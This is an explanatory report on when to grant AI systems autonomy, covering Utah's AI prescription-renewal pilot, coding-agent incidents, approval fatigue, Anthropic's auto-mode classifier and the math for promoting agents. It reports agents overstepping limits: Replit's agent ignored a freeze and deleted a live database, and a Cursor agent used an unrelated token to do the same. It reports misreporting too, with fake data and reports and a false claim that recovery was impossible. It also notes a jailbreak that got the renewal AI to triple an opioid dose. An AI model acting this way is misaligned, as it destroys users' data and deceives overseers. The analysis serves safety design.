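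The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It adds that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but does not specify an acceptable error rate. The physician review is a good reason not to stop the first phase, which is how the state collects its evidence, but it does not address the board's worry about what happens when advance review ends.

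About a month earlier, security researchers had tricked the system behind the renewal service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios. The state replied on its page about the pilot that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That may be true, but the 250 reviewed cases would add little support, because few ordinary patients try to deceive the software. Evidence about how it handles deception has to come from deliberate attacks.

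### Missing laboratory results

On May 6 the state published a longer answer to its critics, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It discusses whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record. The Surescripts data show which drugs a patient has collected, but they don't reliably include blood pressure, kidney function, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

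These gaps matter for common medicines. Kidney function affects whether metformin, a diabetes drug, is safe, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, requires blood tests to check the dose. According to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine pointed out that the AI's escalation rules cannot help if the warning sign is a test result the AI never receives.

The memorandum's main defence is that people already renew prescriptions with limited information. A Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, and a physician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without studying each one. But the office concedes that this comparison is incomplete. Emergency physicians can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient. Past test results are also most useful in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

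The office considered three options: requiring access to records or a free video visit, encouraging patients to choose one of these, or changing nothing. It recommended encouraging patients and having Doctronic record why any decline. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude many of them. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medication as prescribed. Such deaths are a real harm of granting autonomy too late, although nobody yet knows how many of them easier renewals would prevent.

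The argument for encouragement relies partly on the office's statement that the drug list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the list evidently still contained drugs for which missing results could matter. The same memorandum proposes that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, should have current laboratory values on file before a renewal. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposes regular physician visits for people on long-term prednisone.

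The office also proposed dropping flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. Removing the riskiest drugs immediately lowers the harm from errors that reviewers miss, whereas showing that the AI handles flecainide safely would take hundreds of flecainide renewals.

For the remaining drugs, the state could measure how often missing records lead to wrong approvals. It could take a random sample of approved renewals, obtain the patients' full records with their consent, and ask independent physicians to decide again. If none of 300 decisions changed, missing records would be causing wrong approvals in at most about 1 percent of renewals for patients like those in the sample. Patients without a regular doctor would be hardest to include, because many have no recent records.

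## Coding agents: the cost of promoting too early

Utah set the length of its test before letting an AI renew prescriptions alone. Developers rarely do the same for coding agents, which write software and run commands. An agent usually works with its user's logins, so it may be able to change a live system before it has any track record. In three widely reported cases, the people in charge learned how much access the agent had only after something went wrong.

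### Replit, Kiro and PocketOS

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with it, according to SaaStr, his company. He had a prototype within hours, and on the seventh day he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts. The next day he found that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then it deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

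Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent could still change anything because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent also told him that recovery was impossible, but a rollback restored the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones.

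There are conflicting accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

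Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since a person can set permissions too broadly and an agent can then use them to do something drastic. Neither includes a record of Kiro's earlier successes, and Amazon had launched the tool only that July.

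The best-documented case of 2026 comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed to match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the live database in nine seconds.

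Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. According to Railway (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the older interface that the agent used took effect immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS used a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data that weekend.

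The agent's instructions included safety rules, and it later wrote a "confession" listing the ones it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation for almost anything when asked. Crane does not say how many tasks the agent had completed before. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that he still uses AI every day, but told ABC News "I thought we were protected". Such accidents still happen with newer models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that a developer lost data in July 2026 when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

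Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases because none includes a count of earlier successes. Even a long record might not have helped much. Suppose an agent meets a login error once in 200 tasks and reacts destructively to one such error in ten. It would have a 78 percent chance of completing 500 tasks without a destructive reaction. As with Cruise's robotaxis, ordinary use provides little evidence about rare situations. A tester who staged 30 login errors would have a 96 percent chance of seeing the destructive reaction.

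### How approval becomes a habit

Most users promote their agents gradually and without a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so many had evidently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions in its report, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the rise in sessions without approvals may come from users changing a setting to suit themselves.

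A user who has seen 750 sessions without a disaster can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a disaster rate above about one in 250 sessions. If an agent caused a disaster once in 2,000 sessions, 69 percent of users would see none in their first 750. Most of that 69 percent would reasonably feel the agent had earned their trust.

Few developers have a written record to check that feeling against. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did. The autonomy developers allowed also varied more between developers than between kinds of work, which suggests that it depends more on personal habit than on evidence about the task.

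Users who do approve each action may not be reading the requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Users approve 97 percent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but that figure proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent if only one action in 100 were bad.

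Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a careful engineer on a live system would probably do better. People in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did better, but still approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval gave too little information about what the command would do. For example, a request to run a short Python script does not show what the script contains.

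### Anthropic's automatic mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the mode decides which actions to allow.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that fit a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
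3. A separate model, the classifier, judges everything else, including most commands and any change outside the project. A fast first pass leans towards blocking. A slower pass, with written reasoning, then re-examines whatever the first one flagged.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative.

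The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In the later experiment, it blocked 89 percent of the commands that the testers saw. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

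Regardless of the agent's track record, auto mode promotes certain kinds of action for every user from the first session and has the classifier check the rest.

### Promotion by score

Other schemes do depend on the record. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system that scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score, and safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency make up the rest.

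| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1. To move up, its score must stay at least five points above the next tier's minimum for the whole window, so reaching T4 requires a score of 96. An agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum.

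AWS offers these numbers as a starting template and does not justify them. Even 50 actions with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8 percent, which is high for an agent with full access. The score does not require 50 clean actions either. If accuracy were the share of tasks done correctly, an agent could get eight of 50 wrong and still score 96, provided the errors did not lower its other scores. The separate safety minimum is a sensible protection against such averaging, but AWS does not specify its value.

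The rolling window also gives an agent unlimited attempts, like the rule of waiting for ten successes in a row. Even if T4 required 50 straight successes, an agent that is only 95 percent reliable would achieve them after about 240 actions on average.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent used by a bank have a profile instead of a single score. The profile states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. An agent that fails any minimum requirement cannot receive a profile, however good its average. A significant change to the model or its tools can void the profile.

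The draft also treats approval as something to measure. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings indicate. By this standard, Anthropic's testers would not count as real supervision. But Hsu and colleagues set no pass marks, and they list how many times to repeat a test as an open question.

An agent can also learn from its user when to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentions one such system, Hedwig, which draws guidelines from developers' past decisions and feedback. If those decisions were mostly reflexive approvals, such a system could learn to stop asking about actions the developers had never properly considered.

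### The break-even rule

A justified threshold has to depend on what a failure costs, which none of these schemes calculates. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, L the loss from one failure and f the failure rate. If reviewers catch every failure, supervision costs c per action. Without supervision, failures cost fL per action on average. Promotion therefore pays when

f < c/L.

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure put the failure rate at no more than about 3/n. Showing that promotion pays thus takes about

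n = 3L/c failure-free trials.

If a review costs $2, an action whose failure costs $100 needs about 150 failure-free trials, and one whose failure costs $10,000 needs about 15,000. AWS's window of 50 actions could justify removing a $2 review only if a failure cost about $33 or less.

A company that can easily absorb an occasional loss might use the average failure rate instead of the 95 percent bound. Under Laplace's rule, this average is 1/(n + 2) after n successes, which falls to c/L after 48 successes for the $100 failure and 4,998 for the $10,000 failure.

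If reviewers catch only a share d of failures, removing them adds only the failures they would have caught. Promotion is then worthwhile when the failure rate f is below c/(dL), and the number of trials needed falls to 3dL/c.

| Cost of a failure | Reviewers catch everything | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 150 | 90 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 | 2,040 |

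The right-hand column shows that a reviewer who misses most failures is hardly worth $2, not that the agent is safe after 20 trials. At the break-even point for a $10,000 failure, the agent costs almost $15 per action with or without such reviewers. If the action is worth less than that, the company should not be using the agent for it at all.

The lower numbers also assume that every failure in the trials is eventually discovered. A subtle security hole may not be, unlike a deleted database. If the record includes only the failures that reviewers caught, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record rises to 3/(dn). Then d cancels out and the requirement goes back to 3L/c, so careless review no longer lowers it.

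Waiting also costs money, since reviewing 3L/c actions at c each costs 3L, as much as three failures. For the $10,000 failure, that is $30,000. Review offsets some of this by preventing losses in the meantime. If the agent's true failure rate is half the break-even rate and reviewers catch every failure, each $2 review saves $1 on average, so the net cost of waiting is $15,000.

Delay adds to c, so if each approval also holds up work worth $3, c rises to $5 and the requirement falls to 6,000 trials. The delay can be considerable. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode finish about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), although the keenest users may have adopted it first.

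Even 6,000 trials is out of reach for many agents. One that takes 20 risky actions each working day would need 300 working days, and its developers would probably have replaced the model by then. Reducing L is usually quicker. Suppose a deletion costs $10,000 if it is permanent and $100 if someone reverses it, and that someone notices in time in 95 percent of cases. The average loss is then

0.05 × $10,000 + 0.95 × $100 = $595,

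and at $2 per review the number of trials falls from 15,000 to about 890. Railway made this kind of change after the PocketOS deletion, when it extended the 48-hour undo period to the interface that the agent had used.

### Testing a hundred behaviours

A company may test many behaviours at once, such as fixing spelling, updating libraries and merging code. Luck then becomes a larger problem, because each unreliable behaviour has its own chance of a run of successes. Suppose 20 of 100 behaviours are 99 percent reliable and the other 80 are 90 percent reliable, and the company wants to promote only the first group.

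| Rule for promotion | Good behaviours promoted | Bad behaviours promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 successes in 20 trials | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| 50 successes in 50 trials | 12.1 | 0.4 |
| At least 79 successes in 80 trials | 16.2 | 0.2 |

A bad behaviour has only a 12 percent chance of 20 straight successes, but 80 behaviours are bad, so they make up more than a third of those promoted. If each promoted behaviour then runs 100 times a month, the bad ones cause about 97 of the 114 monthly failures.

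Requiring 50 successes in a row removes nearly all the bad behaviours but also rejects eight of the 20 good ones. Allowing one failure in 80 trials removes more of the bad behaviours and rejects fewer good ones, but takes 30 more trials per behaviour. To keep the chance of promoting even one bad behaviour below 5 percent, a failure-free test would have to last 70 trials, and about half of the good behaviours would fail it.

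These results depend on the mix of candidates. If 80 of the behaviours were good and 20 bad, the 20-trial rule would promote about 65 good ones and two or three bad ones. A company does not know its mix in advance, but it can roughly estimate it from how many behaviours fail. In the original example, about 74 of the 100 would fail the 20-trial test, which strongly suggests that some of the 26 that passed were lucky.

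Retrying would undo most of the benefit of testing. If the company kept running each behaviour until it reached 20 successes in a row, it would eventually promote all 100, and the bad ones would need only about 72 trials each on average.

### Demotion after a failure

Demotion, or going back to approving each action, limits the harm from a false promotion. Suppose a company promotes a behaviour after 50 straight successes, demotes it after any failure and then requires another 50 straight successes. A 99 percent reliable behaviour would run for 100 actions on average before failing and then need about 65 supervised actions to be promoted again, so about 60 percent of its actions would be unsupervised. A 90 percent reliable behaviour would run for 10 actions on average and then need about 1,930 supervised ones, so it would almost never run unsupervised.

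A bad behaviour that gets promoted therefore fails only once per promotion, as long as somebody notices the failure. If reviewers check only a sample of actions, as Utah plans to, the behaviour may fail many times before anyone notices. Even one failure is too many if it permanently deletes a live database.

When errors do little harm, demoting a behaviour after every failure is unnecessarily strict. A company could instead check each block of 50 actions and demote a behaviour that failed at least twice in it. This rule would demote the behaviour that succeeds 99 percent of the time in about 9 percent of blocks, and the one that succeeds 90 percent of the time in about 97 percent.

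After a severe failure, the cause matters much more than the average. AWS immediately lowers an agent's tier when its safety score drops too far, and restores the last stable version. Anthropic's auto mode does something similar on a smaller scale, returning control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that has deleted a live database should lose the power to delete until somebody understands why it did so. The retest should recreate the situation that led to the failure.

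### Permission by size of loss

A company can promote an agent for some kinds of action before others, since the break-even rule gives a separate requirement for each. The losses below are illustrative, and each review again costs $2.

| Action | Loss from a failure | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | $1 | None |
| Open a pull request for a person to check | $20 | 30 |
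| Issue a refund | $100 | 150 |
| Release code to the live system | $10,000 | 15,000 |
| Delete a live database permanently | $1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |

The first action needs no trials because reviewing it costs more than getting it wrong. The last action needs 1.5 million trials, which no company will ever run, so a person should keep approving it or the agent should not be able to do it.

This kind of partial promotion also makes supervision cheaper. If ten of an agent's 1,000 actions are releases or deletions and the rest are harmless, reviewing only the ten costs $20 instead of $2,000. Reviewers are also likely to be more alert for ten requests than for a thousand. It may help to ask them about larger decisions too, since Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action.

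Some systems already divide permissions this way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can freely edit files in the user's project but must always ask before submitting a job. They must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because doing so could change their own permissions. The coding agent that Hsu and colleagues use as an example may read code, run tests and open pull requests, but it may not merge or release anything. Its profile lasts at most a month.

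The software that carries out the action has to enforce the limits. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters and Crane's safety rules were only text for a model to read, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Railway already offered tokens that covered a single project or environment, but Crane's covered his whole account, and the process for creating a token had not made the difference obvious. Before giving an agent any work, a company can test such a limit by trying to delete a dummy database that the agent's credentials should not be able to reach. If the deletion succeeds even once, the limit does not hold.
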